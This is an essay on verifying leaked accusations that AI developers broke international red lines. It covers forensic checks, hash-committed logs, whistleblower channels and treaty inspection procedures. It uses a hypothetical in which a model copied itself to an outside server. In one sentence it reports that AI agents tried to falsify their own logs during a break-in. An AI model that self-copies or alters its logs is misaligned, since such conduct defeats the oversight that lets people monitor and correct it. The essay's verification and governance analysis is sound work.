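An examiner can check a training log with arithmetic. Suppose a leaked log records 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 10,000 chips in ten days, and each chip can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Baker and colleagues describe achieving half the maximum rate as common in training. At that rate, the chips would complete about 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in ten days, and the recorded run would take more than 230 days. Even if a careful forger made the log's figures consistent, they could not change the electricity meter readings.

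If the accused company cooperates, an examiner could also repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes partial reruns to check which rules of behaviour a developer trained into its model. Power records help less with small experiments because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, AI research needs relatively few chips.

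A **model transcript** is harder to check because the same question can produce different answers. Baker and colleagues trace this variation to six causes, including deliberate randomness, rounding errors and the other requests a system is processing at the time. They think a developer could control all six. An examiner with the exact model, input and settings could then rerun a conversation and expect the same words. A match would be strong evidence that the model had produced the text. If nobody had recorded the settings, a mismatch would be only weak evidence of forgery.

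Even a genuine transcript can mislead if the leaker leaves out the user's request that the model play a villain. The provider's logs might contain the full conversation, but some companies let customers opt out of having their data stored. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a text came from a particular model. The test needs a large amount of text and access to at least part of the developer's training data, which the developer may not want to disclose.

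A **model file** contains the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, and these can reveal whether it descends from another model. Training starts from random numbers, and later fine-tuning usually changes the model's numbers only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a test that matches each small unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. The units tend to match in their original order if one model descends from the other, while the order looks random if the two are unrelated. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of public models.

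Someone can defeat that test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues developed another that realigns them first. The new test worked even after they retrained whole layers of a model, but it does not give an exact probability of error. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a less accurate method for examiners who can only send questions to a model. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the family relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed.

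These tests identify a model's ancestor, which may have been made by someone other than the people who last trained the model. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2, which Meta had released to the public. An examiner who blamed the ancestor's maker would have wrongly accused Meta. If a leaked model with a forbidden ability descends from a publicly available one, almost anyone could have added the ability.

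A supposed **live witness** may be a real person who knows nothing about the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute and listed real experts who had never agreed to join, so a call to any of them would have exposed it. Other witnesses may not exist. In April 2026, social media users shared a claim that OpenAI was building portals to summon aliens, which they attributed to a former manager's interview with *The New Yorker*. IBTimes UK's *Alien Portal Claim Sparks Panic* found no record of such an interview.

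Named witnesses are easier to assess. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 for mishandling confidential information. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three published a letter about their dismissal and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Because OpenAI had confirmed that they worked there, an examiner did not have to establish whether they were real insiders and could concentrate on whose account was accurate.

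Baker and colleagues suggest checking a supposed employee's publications and social media, and whether he has the knowledge his job would require. They also suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone has independently confirmed the claim, because financial rewards could encourage false accusations.

A real insider can also be tricked into giving misleading evidence. *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Russian pranksters posing as a Ukrainian official spoke to senior OpenAI national security staff, who said they wanted to expand the company's offensive military AI. The staff did say this, but wanting to expand military work does not prove that anyone has broken a rule. An official investigation could create similar confusion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a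 secret AI project. If the researchers' messages leaked without that context, readers could think the project was real when investigators had invented it.

### The cost of a full rebuttal

Suppose the memo and test report from the hypothetical self-copying case are forgeries. The laboratory could answer them most convincingly by publishing its real test results, training records and internal messages from the same period. But competitors would learn how it builds its models, and hackers might learn where its defences are weak. If the forged documents describe a military project, the government may forbid the laboratory from disclosing anything.

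Refusing to answer is also risky. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a state guilty if it won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise a guilty state could avoid being caught by keeping inspectors out, but the presumption may force an innocent state to choose between exposing its secrets and looking guilty.

Arms inspectors have sometimes avoided this problem by collecting only the information they needed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, although the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with little disruption by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI systems have no equivalent measurement.

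Software that examined the laboratory's files in a sealed system and reported only whether the laboratory had complied would come closest to checking the accusation without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues favour this approach, but much of the technology still needs development or testing. If the accuser disputed a simple yes or no, inspectors would want to see more, and even a few kilobytes of data could reveal an important algorithm.

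A rival might make a false accusation to get its inspectors inside a data centre. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who came to measure a data centre's computing power might also learn about its security systems. Some tests could reveal unknown properties of a model and so help a rival improve its own models.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic. It acknowledges that states might prefer an arms race to an inspection that exposes military secrets, but argues that they could reduce the risk of exposure fairly easily by keeping the most advanced AI training off military computers. They might also accept some exposure because a treaty on superintelligence would be so valuable. This is plausible for a planned inspection, which a state can prepare for. But a forger could place the alleged breach in the one project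 that the accused cannot open to inspectors. An examiner should notice when an accusation is that convenient for the accuser, though a state that really broke the rule would probably choose a secret project too.

### How much a leak should change an examiner's mind

An examiner who cannot get a full rebuttal still has to decide how seriously to take the leak. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 laboratories under suspicion, 200 (2 per cent) have broken the rule. Half of the guilty laboratories are the subject of a convincing leak. When forgery is expensive, only one in twenty of the innocent ones are. A convincing leak is therefore ten times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 10.

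The examiner multiplies the odds of guilt by that ratio. The odds start at 2 to 98 and become 20 to 98, a probability of 20/118, or about 17 per cent. If forgery is so easy that a quarter of innocent laboratories also face a convincing leak, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to about 4 per cent.

Now suppose the examiner obtains electricity records without the accuser's help, and the records match the training run described in the leak. Such a match occurs in 80 per cent of guilty cases and 4 per cent of innocent ones, so it is 20 times as likely if the accused is guilty. All these numbers are invented.

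| | Expensive forgery | Cheap forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty laboratories with a leak | 100 | 100 |
| Innocent laboratories with a leak | 490 | 2,450 |
| Probability of guilt after the leak | 17 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Guilty laboratories that also match the records | 80 | 80 |
| Innocent laboratories that also match the records | About 20 | 98 |
| Probability of guilt after the match | 80 per cent | 45 per cent |

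A probability of 45 per cent would justify an inspection but not a punishment. The examiner would need an independent check with a ratio of 100 instead of 20 to get back to 80 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If 10 per cent of the laboratories were guilty, the easily forged leak and the matching records would together raise the probability of guilt to about 82 per cent. An accuser and an accused state will rarely agree on the starting figure, which is a good reason to look for checks strong enough to persuade both.

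Forged text has become cheap to produce. Cybernews' *Claude AI targeted in pro-Russian propaganda scheme* describes files stolen from John Mark Dougan, an American who produces Russian propaganda and who confirmed that the files were genuine. According to the files, he produced 43,000 AI-written articles a month at a cost of about $23,000, or roughly 53 cents each. A believable technical leak would need more care than a propaganda article.

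A second leak can restore the lost confidence if it is independent of the first. Two such leaks, each with a ratio of 10, would raise the probability from 2 to about 67 per cent. But the examiner can multiply the ratios only if the second leak is still ten times as likely under a true accusation as under a false one once the first has appeared. The condition fails if one hidden person supplied both, because a forger who has sent a memo to one newspaper can send a matching chat log to another as easily as a genuine insider can. The second leak then has a ratio of about 1, and the probability stays at 17 per cent.

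The second leak could count against the accusation. Suppose 90 per cent of forgers would plant another document, but only 45 per cent of genuine insiders would risk sending one. The second leak would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and reduce the probability from 17 to about 9 per cent.

A CIA analyst could have mistakenly counted the earlier Italian intelligence reports as a second source alongside the Niger uranium papers, when the reports described the same forgeries.

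Even a large number of human sources may not be independent. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that on 24 November 2026 Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI about the safety of unreleased models. Some of them may have heard the same claims in the same meetings, so they cannot be counted as two dozen independent observations. However, they came from two competing companies and disagreed about whether training should stop, so a single hidden source is unlikely.

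## Forensic checks on AI company records

If an examiner cannot establish how many independent witnesses support an accusation, they can look for records that neither side could have changed after the dispute began. In the hypothetical self-copying case, according to the leaked report, a model copied itself to an outside server in 14 of 50 trials. The laboratory might reply that the real figure was 4 and that someone added a digit.

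### Originals and server records

The leaked file's metadata is the weakest evidence, since anyone can edit it before release. Comparing the file with the laboratory's original is better, but the laboratory can alter its copy before showing it to the examiner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that companies could start reporting their own test results almost immediately, but that unverified results provide "very little confidence". A copy held by an outside testing firm or a government institute is stronger evidence. A backup with a cloud provider also helps, unless the laboratory's administrators can overwrite it.

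Many document systems keep earlier versions of a file and record who opened, edited or printed it. If the head of research wrote the memo, there should be traces of drafts, emails and downloads on several machines, and an outside forger would have to break into all of them to plant matching traces.

However, the laboratory controls those machines. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that a developer can remove, edit or regenerate ordinary training logs without leaving any sign. If an examiner finds no trace of the memo on a server, the laboratory may therefore be innocent, or it may have deleted the evidence. An AI agent that can write to its own logs can also falsify them, as OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to do during the Hugging Face break-in. Sending each log entry immediately to a machine the agent cannot reach would make this harder.

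### Repeating the test on the model

If the laboratory gives the examiner access to the model, the examiner can rerun the 50 trials. Suppose 4 succeed. If the true success rate were 14 in 50, or 28 per cent, 4 or fewer successes would occur by chance in only about one in 2,000 such reruns. The leaked figure would then be wrong, or describe a different model or test. If about 14 succeed, it matters much less who wrote the report, because the examiner has confirmed its main claim.

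The company might give the examiner a safer model than the one in the report. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes a way to identify a model without seeing its internal numbers. The examiner asks the model a trivial question many times, accepts only one-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word), and compares the frequency of each answer with its frequency in earlier samples from the model. A company would find it hard to fake this pattern without imitating the whole model. But outsiders are unlikely to have earlier samples from a model that never left the company.

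Reproducing a particular transcript is harder than reproducing a success rate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the token the model rated most likely. A tiny rounding difference can change one word and everything after it.

Their own method allows for such differences. Much AI software chooses a token by picking the candidate *i* with the highest ℓ<sub>i</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>i</sub>, where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for that candidate, *g*<sub>i</sub> is a random number and *T* is a setting that controls how much chance matters. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that produces the same sequence every time.

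An examiner with the model, the input and the seed can recompute the totals and measure how far each token in the transcript falls below the token with the highest total. The gap is zero when the two tokens match and small when rounding has changed a close choice. Large gaps suggest that someone edited the text or used a different model. When provider and examiner used the same seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. A leaker who copies only the text of a conversation will not have the seed, so the laboratory would have to supply it.

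A laboratory can also prevent the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes free software that gives repeatable outputs but runs about 34 per cent slower on average. That slowdown seems acceptable for important safety tests, though companies may not want it for every customer's request.

Even an exact match does not prove that the laboratory ran the conversation. A forger with a copy of the model could try thousands of seeds, keep the most alarming output and present it as a record of the laboratory's test. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops mathematical proofs that a model would produce a given text, acknowledges that proof of a replay is not evidence of an earlier run. To show that the laboratory ran the conversation, the examiner needs a record made at the time.

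### Fixing the log in advance

An AI company can protect its records with a hash commitment. It deposits the hash of a record with an outside body and reveals the record itself only if a dispute arises. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the record has not changed since the deposit.

Short entries need extra protection because someone who knew the format of the test log could hash every possible result, from 0 of 50 to 50 of 50, and see which hash matched. The laboratory therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and stores the number with the entry.

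A large laboratory would have too many log entries to deposit a hash for each one. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes into one, so a laboratory whose systems write 1,024 log entries in a day could deposit a single hash for all of them.

1. The laboratory hashes each entry together with its random number, which gives 1,024 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512.
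3. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. That takes ten rounds of pairing in all, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.
4. At midnight it sends the root to the outside body, which adds the time and signs both. This signed statement is a trusted timestamp.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that the root changes if anyone later changes, adds or deletes a record. The outside body therefore doesn't need to have read any of the 1,024 entries to detect whether the laboratory has since altered the set.

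Suppose entry 700 records the self-copying test. To prove that this entry was in the log, the laboratory reveals the entry, its random number and ten other hashes. The examiner hashes the entry and combines the result with the hash of entry 699, which gives the hash for entries 699 and 700. Combining that with the hash for 697 and 698 gives the hash for 697 to 700, and combining that with the hash for 701 to 704 gives the hash for 697 to 704. Each step doubles the number of entries covered. The tenth hash covers entries 1 to 512, and combining it with the hash for 513 to 1,024 should give the deposited root.

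With the widely used SHA-256 method, each hash is 32 bytes long, so the ten take up 320 bytes. A log of about a million entries would need twenty hashes. The other entries remain secret, and nobody knows a practical way to invent a different entry that produces the same root.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps with hashes in 1991, and their company later published a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. Backdating a record would have required changing every library's copy of the newspaper. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies the same ideas to AI agents by sealing the record of each session, adding a trusted timestamp and entering the record in a Merkle tree.

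The deposits should go to one agreed body on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the laboratory could deposit an accurate log with one body and a doctored log with another, then cite whichever suited it. Crosby and Wallach add in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that whoever keeps a log should have to prove on demand that individual entries are still there and that today's log is consistent with earlier versions. Merkle trees allow both proofs. Certificate Transparency, a public system for detecting wrongly issued website certificates, already uses them on a very large scale.

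### Comparing a leaked log with the committed one

Suppose the laboratory opens its log for the day of the test. The examiner could find any of the following.

| Finding | What it establishes | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked entry and its random number lead to the deposited root | The exact entry was in the laboratory's log by midnight | An employee, intruder or AI system wrote a false entry before the deposit |
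| The committed entry gives 4 successes, not 14 | The laboratory had recorded 4 by midnight and did not change the entry after the leak | The laboratory recorded a false result, or the leak describes another test |
| The committed log contains no such test | The laboratory did not enter the test in this log that day | The test never happened, or the laboratory left it out |
| The laboratory's records do not produce the deposited root | The records are not the ones it committed to | Someone tampered with them, or the laboratory stored them badly |

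A mismatch therefore protects an honest laboratory from the accusation that it rewrote its records in response to the leak, but it does not prove that the leaked figure is false. A laboratory that planned to break the rule could have recorded "4 of 50" on the day of the test and kept the real result elsewhere.

If a leaker retypes an entry and adds a space, the hashes will not match, so the examiner should compare the wording before calling the leaked version a forgery. The timestamp gives only the latest time the entry could have been written. If the test ended at ten in the morning, the laboratory had fourteen hours to alter the result before the midnight deposit. Hourly deposits would leave at most an hour.

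If the laboratory cannot prove that its log contains an entry it has acknowledged, that also counts against it. In Certificate Transparency, anyone with a signed receipt from a log can later demand proof that the log contains the certificate. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) treats failure to supply that proof as evidence that the log has not operated correctly. An AI laboratory could give its testers similar receipts, and a tester whose result later disappeared could use one to show that it had been recorded.

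Researchers who design such logs acknowledge that an intact record can be false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that commits a developer to its data, its intermediate results and the final model. The ledger can show that the record is intact, but not that the developer trained the model correctly. Crosby and Wallach add that their method protects only events logged before the log-keeper turned dishonest, and outsiders may not know when that happened.

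### Checking what the log leaves out

Baker and colleagues divide the problem of false and missing entries into two questions: whether a developer's declared uses of its chips are accurate, and whether it has left any out.

An examiner can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. *OVIG* (2026) has the developer commit to saved versions of the model at regular intervals. The examiners then choose some intervals at random, obtain the data behind them and repeat the training from one saved version to the next. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false and the examiners checked 50, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of choosing at least one false interval. Baker and colleagues caution that a developer might be able to fake results that pass a partial rerun, so examiners would need further tests. The method cannot check a run that the developer never declared, because examiners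 would have no intervals to choose from.

Examiners can look for undeclared runs by comparing the computing that took place with what the developer declared. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If it ran throughout and the declared work accounts for 6.9 million, the developer has to explain the other 300,000. Power meters could help even if the developer inflated its declarations, because the declared work would then look unusually slow or use the wrong amount of electricity.

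However, a self-copying test that used 100 chips for three days would take 7,200 chip-hours, a thousandth of the cluster's monthly total, which could easily fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to rules on large-scale computing, which uses thousands of chips for months, but a rule against self-copying could cover far smaller projects.

Chips could also produce the records through hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key built into it to sign a statement of which code, data and model it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a similar record for AI systems that assess grant applications, with checks to confirm that the computer loaded the approved model, that nobody changed the output, and that the timestamp predates any dispute. A safety test could use the same design.

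Baker and colleagues think that chips whose basic software only accepts approved code might be able to produce complete records, so that a developer could not delete a certificate or decline to make one. But they doubt current AI chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use to protect computations. Governments would also need to trust the manufacturer, which would be difficult in an agreement between the United States and China.

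In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest placing separate devices on the network between chips to make hash commitments about the data that passes through. The accused state would later reveal the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Software there would check the data against the commitments and the rules, and only the verdict would leave the building. They think such devices might take only months to design and install, but acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown.

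*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature.

| Evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Usable now, according to Ansari | They do not cover a company's own data centres |
| Power meters | Usable now for rough estimates, according to Ansari | They cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing |
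| Inspection of data centres | Usable now, according to Ansari | Inspectors cannot watch every site continuously |
| Hashes showing that the trained, tested and released models are the same | One to four years away in 2025, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Current chips may not be secure enough |
| Proof that a developer trained a model as declared | Still needs research, according to Ansari | Developers may be able to fake it |
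| Counters built into AI chips | Up to four years to develop and four more to become widespread, according to an estimate Ansari cites | Older chips would not have them |
| A full system for checking data-centre computations | Not possible in 2025, but likely after five years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues | States would have to pay for it and let inspectors in |

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* fits this order. Inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to the chips, and monitoring built into the chips would come later.

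In a dispute in the near future, an examiner would have to rely mainly on billing records, electricity data, inspections and any logs for which the laboratory had chosen to make hash commitments. A laboratory could start making these commitments without new hardware or a treaty, and the committed logs would be useful even if the rest of the system took years to build.

### When authentication exposes the source

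The details that connect a file to a laboratory can also identify the person who leaked it. For example, an access log that proves a memo is genuine also lists everyone who opened it, so if only six people did, the laboratory can narrow its search for the leaker to them.

This happened to Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. In May 2017 she sent *The Intercept* a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. A reporter gave the government a copy to check whether it was genuine. Officials noticed creases, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. The agency's records listed six people who had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had used her work computer to email *The Intercept*. A court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

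Robert Graham, who had tested the Podesta emails, found faint yellow dots on the copy that *The Intercept* published. They encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Many colour printers add such dots to every page. The dots would have helped to authenticate the report, but they could also have led investigators to Winner if the access records had not.

Some organisations add identifying marks deliberately. In a canary trap, the sender gives each recipient a slightly different copy of a document and waits to see which version leaks. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Ten such gaps can distinguish 1,024 recipients.

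Canary traps, in which each recipient gets a slightly different version of a document, also complicate the forensic checks. A genuine leaked copy will differ from the laboratory's master copy, so its hash will not match, and an examiner who does not know about the trap may conclude that someone altered it. The laboratory could tell from the variation that the leak is genuine and who leaked it, yet still publicly call it a forgery. To prevent this, the laboratory's cryptographic commitments would have to cover every version it sent out.

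Retyping the text removes marks such as printer dots and unusual spacing, but not differences in wording. Two employees who compare their copies may find those differences, though each has to trust the other. A summary in the leaker's own words is safer still, but it gives the examiner no original text to test.

Examiners can reduce the danger by never showing the laboratory the leaked file. Asking for proof of entry 700 alone would reveal which record had leaked, so they could ask for every self-copying test from a three-month period and look for the relevant one themselves. If the outside body held all 1,024 entry hashes instead of only the root, examiners could check a leaked entry without contacting the laboratory. Those hashes would take only 32 kilobytes a day, and the random numbers would keep the entries secret. The leaker would need to copy the random number along with the entry.

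A neutral data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose could compare a leaked file with the laboratory's records and report only whether they matched. ZK Email can already do something similar for emails with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An employee could use it to prove that an email has a valid DKIM signature from the laboratory's domain while hiding the recipient's address. They would still have to hide any wording that might be part of a canary trap.

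An insider may be able to report a false declaration without taking a file. Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their company has declared to inspectors, and holding regular private meetings where they can report anything false. If inspectors meet everyone routinely, a meeting does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. The protection is much weaker in a secret project with only four staff, since the company could easily guess who had talked.

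## Procedures for hearing an accusation

When an insider reports a forbidden AI project, a careless recipient can ruin the evidence within days. No international body has a procedure for hearing accusations that a state or company crossed an AI red line. However, European law, arms control treaties, UN guidance and court rules together cover every stage of a case, from receiving a file to correcting a mistaken finding.

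### Receiving the report

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to such a developer send a report and supporting documents anonymously, in any EU language. These people include contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six at most.

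A secure inbox lets the sender return to read updates and answer questions without giving a name. Those questions can help test whether a document is authentic. Casey Newton exposed the food-delivery hoaxer partly by asking for things a real employee could have supplied. In the hypothetical self-copying case, the AI Office could ask who else received the memo or which cloud account paid for the tests. A forger with a chatbot can improvise an answer to almost anything, so the best questions have answers that can be checked against a record or with a person the sender does not control.

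According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all the channel's reports and need the sender's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them. It acknowledges that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

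Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but only if EU law governs their contracts. An engineer in California can use the channel but would not have that protection. People with no professional connection to a developer must instead use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which requires a name and contact details and does not accept complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model developers. A stranger who found the self-copying documents on a file-sharing site therefore could not use either tool to report a breach of those duties.

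A treaty could offer broader protection. *Article X* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would cover anyone with material information, including suppliers, public officials and researchers. They could report to a new international agency, anonymously if they wished. Governments would have to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, and companies could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them.

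This protection applies only if the person acts "in good faith" and provides "credible information", and the article defines neither term. The agency would find it hard to judge the good faith of someone whose name it does not know. It could judge whether the information was credible, but a forged document can also be credible in the ordinary sense of believable. The article sets no test of authenticity for evidence from either the whistleblower or a government.

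### Preserving the file

Whoever receives a leaked file should secure it before trying to judge it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, is a guide to this for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses with material they find online. It is not binding, but courts need much of what it recommends. OHCHR explains that lawyers must typically establish the authenticity and chain of custody of such material before a court will admit it, and that poor collection methods can make it too unreliable to establish facts.

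AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol*, a short summary by an American defence technology association, lists the main principles. Investigators should preserve digital material in a way that maintains its authenticity, document the chain of custody, and decide what kind of proceedings they are collecting it for. With the two self-copying documents, the recipient would take these steps:

1. Save each file exactly as it was posted, along with the web address, the surrounding page and the time.
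2. Compute a hash of each file immediately and have an outside service timestamp it.
3. Lock the originals away and examine only copies.
4. Record everyone who opens a copy and what they do to it.

The hard drive with Hunter Biden's emails shows what happens when evidence is poorly preserved. Several people had written files to it before any expert saw it, and most of its contents became impossible to verify. But even good preservation can't prove that a file is genuine, because the record of custody starts when the investigator collects the file and leaves out anything a forger did before then.

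The accused party's records need protection as well, since a laboratory may delete old logs automatically. In American courts, when a party to a lawsuit deliberately destroys electronic records that it had a duty to keep, the judge may presume that they were unfavourable to it. An AI regulator could impose a similar duty by ordering a laboratory to keep its records, in terms broad enough not to reveal which record had leaked.

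### The accused party's reply

The accused party often has the original document, so examiners should ask for its response early. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets a timetable. A state with doubts about another can send it a question through the Executive Council, the convention's governing body of 41 member states. The council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the accused state has up to ten days to reply. If the accuser finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for more, and the council may have a group of experts examine all the available information and write a factual report. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the accuser can ask for a special session of all the convention's members.

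A laboratory can probably search its document system for a memo within ten days. It could also alter the memo in that time, so laboratories have good reason to deposit hashes of their records before any dispute begins.

The convention's procedure is also less suitable for AI cases because the council passes the reply to the accuser and tells all the member states about the request. The accuser in an AI case may well be a competitor, and a full reply would show it how the laboratory tests and trains its models. Only the examiners should receive the full reply, and the accuser should get a summary. *Article X* applies a similar principle to inspections by letting inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty.

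A newspaper or regulator that holds a leaked file also has to decide whether to publish it before the accused has replied. Publication can produce evidence that a confidential inquiry would miss. A recipient of the genuine memo might come forward with another copy, and the changes to the Open Society Foundations' files were discovered because two versions were public. Publication also prevents an official who is afraid of a powerful company from suppressing the document.

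Publishing a leaked document before it has been examined can give a forger the headline they wanted, even if examiners later find that the document is fake. Readers may remember the accusation and miss the correction. Publication can also expose an honest source, through the tracking dots some printers add to each page or through a canary trap, in which each recipient gets a slightly different copy. No later finding can undo that exposure.

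Examining the file first seems better for an accusation about something that has already happened, such as a past training run, provided there is a deadline. The nuclear inspectors took about a month to examine the Niger papers, and Bahrain's examiners took less than four weeks with Qatar's originals. Adding ten days for a reply suggests a limit of about six weeks. Six months, the AI Office's maximum for feedback, would leave an innocent company under suspicion for too long and give a guilty one too much time. In the meantime, the recipient could publish only the file's hash, which would later prove that nobody had changed the file during the examination.

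If an accusation concerns a continuing danger, the recipient should warn those at risk without waiting to verify it. For example, if a leaked log suggests that a system is attacking hospitals, the recipient should tell the hospitals and say that the log is unverified. The hospitals can then check their own networks, which is also the fastest way to find out whether the log is true.

### Inspecting on the strength of a leak

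If the reply doesn't resolve the accusation, the accuser may want inspectors to visit the site. Under Chemical Weapons Convention rules, which differ from the draft treaty's on almost every point, any member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accuser must supply all appropriate information behind its suspicion and must not make unfounded requests. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

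| | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | Draft treaty, Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | A member state | A member state, or the council after analysis by the agency's own staff |
| Council vote | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters vote to stop it | The inspection goes ahead only if a majority approves |
| Votes of accuser and accused | Excluded | Not excluded by the article |
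| Time allowed | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country | Access to the site within 24 hours of the agency's call |
| Choice of inspectors | The organisation's director-general | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them |
| Limit on inspections | None in the article | 20 a year in each member's territory, unless the council changes the limit |
| Abusive requests | The council reviews them and may make the accuser share the cost | No provision in the article |

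The voting rules matter most when many governments are undecided. On a council of 41, an accuser would need 21 votes to get an investigation under the draft treaty's rule. Under the chemical weapons rule, the investigation could go ahead with no votes in favor, as long as 11 members declined to vote against it. When Russia complained to the Security Council about laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, only three of the fifteen members voted against an investigation. A rule like Article IX would have let that investigation go ahead, which might have been better for Ukraine than the inconclusive result it got.

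The filter in Article IX would stop few forgeries. It is designed to block requests that are baseless on their face, and a well-made forged memo gives the council an apparently serious reason to inspect. If the accuser sincerely believes the memo is real, it is not abusing the procedure either. The director-general checks that a request meets the formal requirements, but twelve hours is far too short to authenticate a document. The filter is also largely untested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

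The draft treaty gives its council slightly more room. Before it votes, the council may request additional information from any country, and Article X sets no deadline for this. The council could ask for the original file, an account of how the accuser got it, and any doubts the accuser's own analysts raised. Someone at the US State Department suspected the Niger papers within days, about four months before the inspectors received them. A binding duty to disclose such doubts would be simple to add to the article.

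Once the council has called an inspection, the draft's 24-hour limit leaves little time to move equipment but enough to delete a model or send it over the network. Officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, which would make it difficult to remove thousands of chips but would not protect the model. An order to preserve records would therefore have to take effect when the council calls the inspection, if not earlier.

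The council could inspect on a leak alone or wait for a second source. *Article X* requires only "credible information", and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention don't need a second source either. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 suspected laboratories, when forgery was easy, convincing leaks pointed to 100 guilty laboratories and 2,450 innocent ones. Inspectors who acted on leaks alone would therefore make about 25 wasted visits for each useful one. If they also required matching electricity records, they would visit only 98 innocent laboratories, but they would miss 20 of the 100 guilty ones.

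Those 20 would probably include the small, secret projects that leave no trace in electricity data and whose few staff may include only one possible witness. A strict second-source rule would therefore protect the most careful violators. Without such a rule, a rival could use easily made forgeries to get inspectors sent into any data centre it wanted to study. The draft's cap of 20 inspections a year would limit this abuse, but it would also let a guilty state's friends use up the quota with weak accusations.

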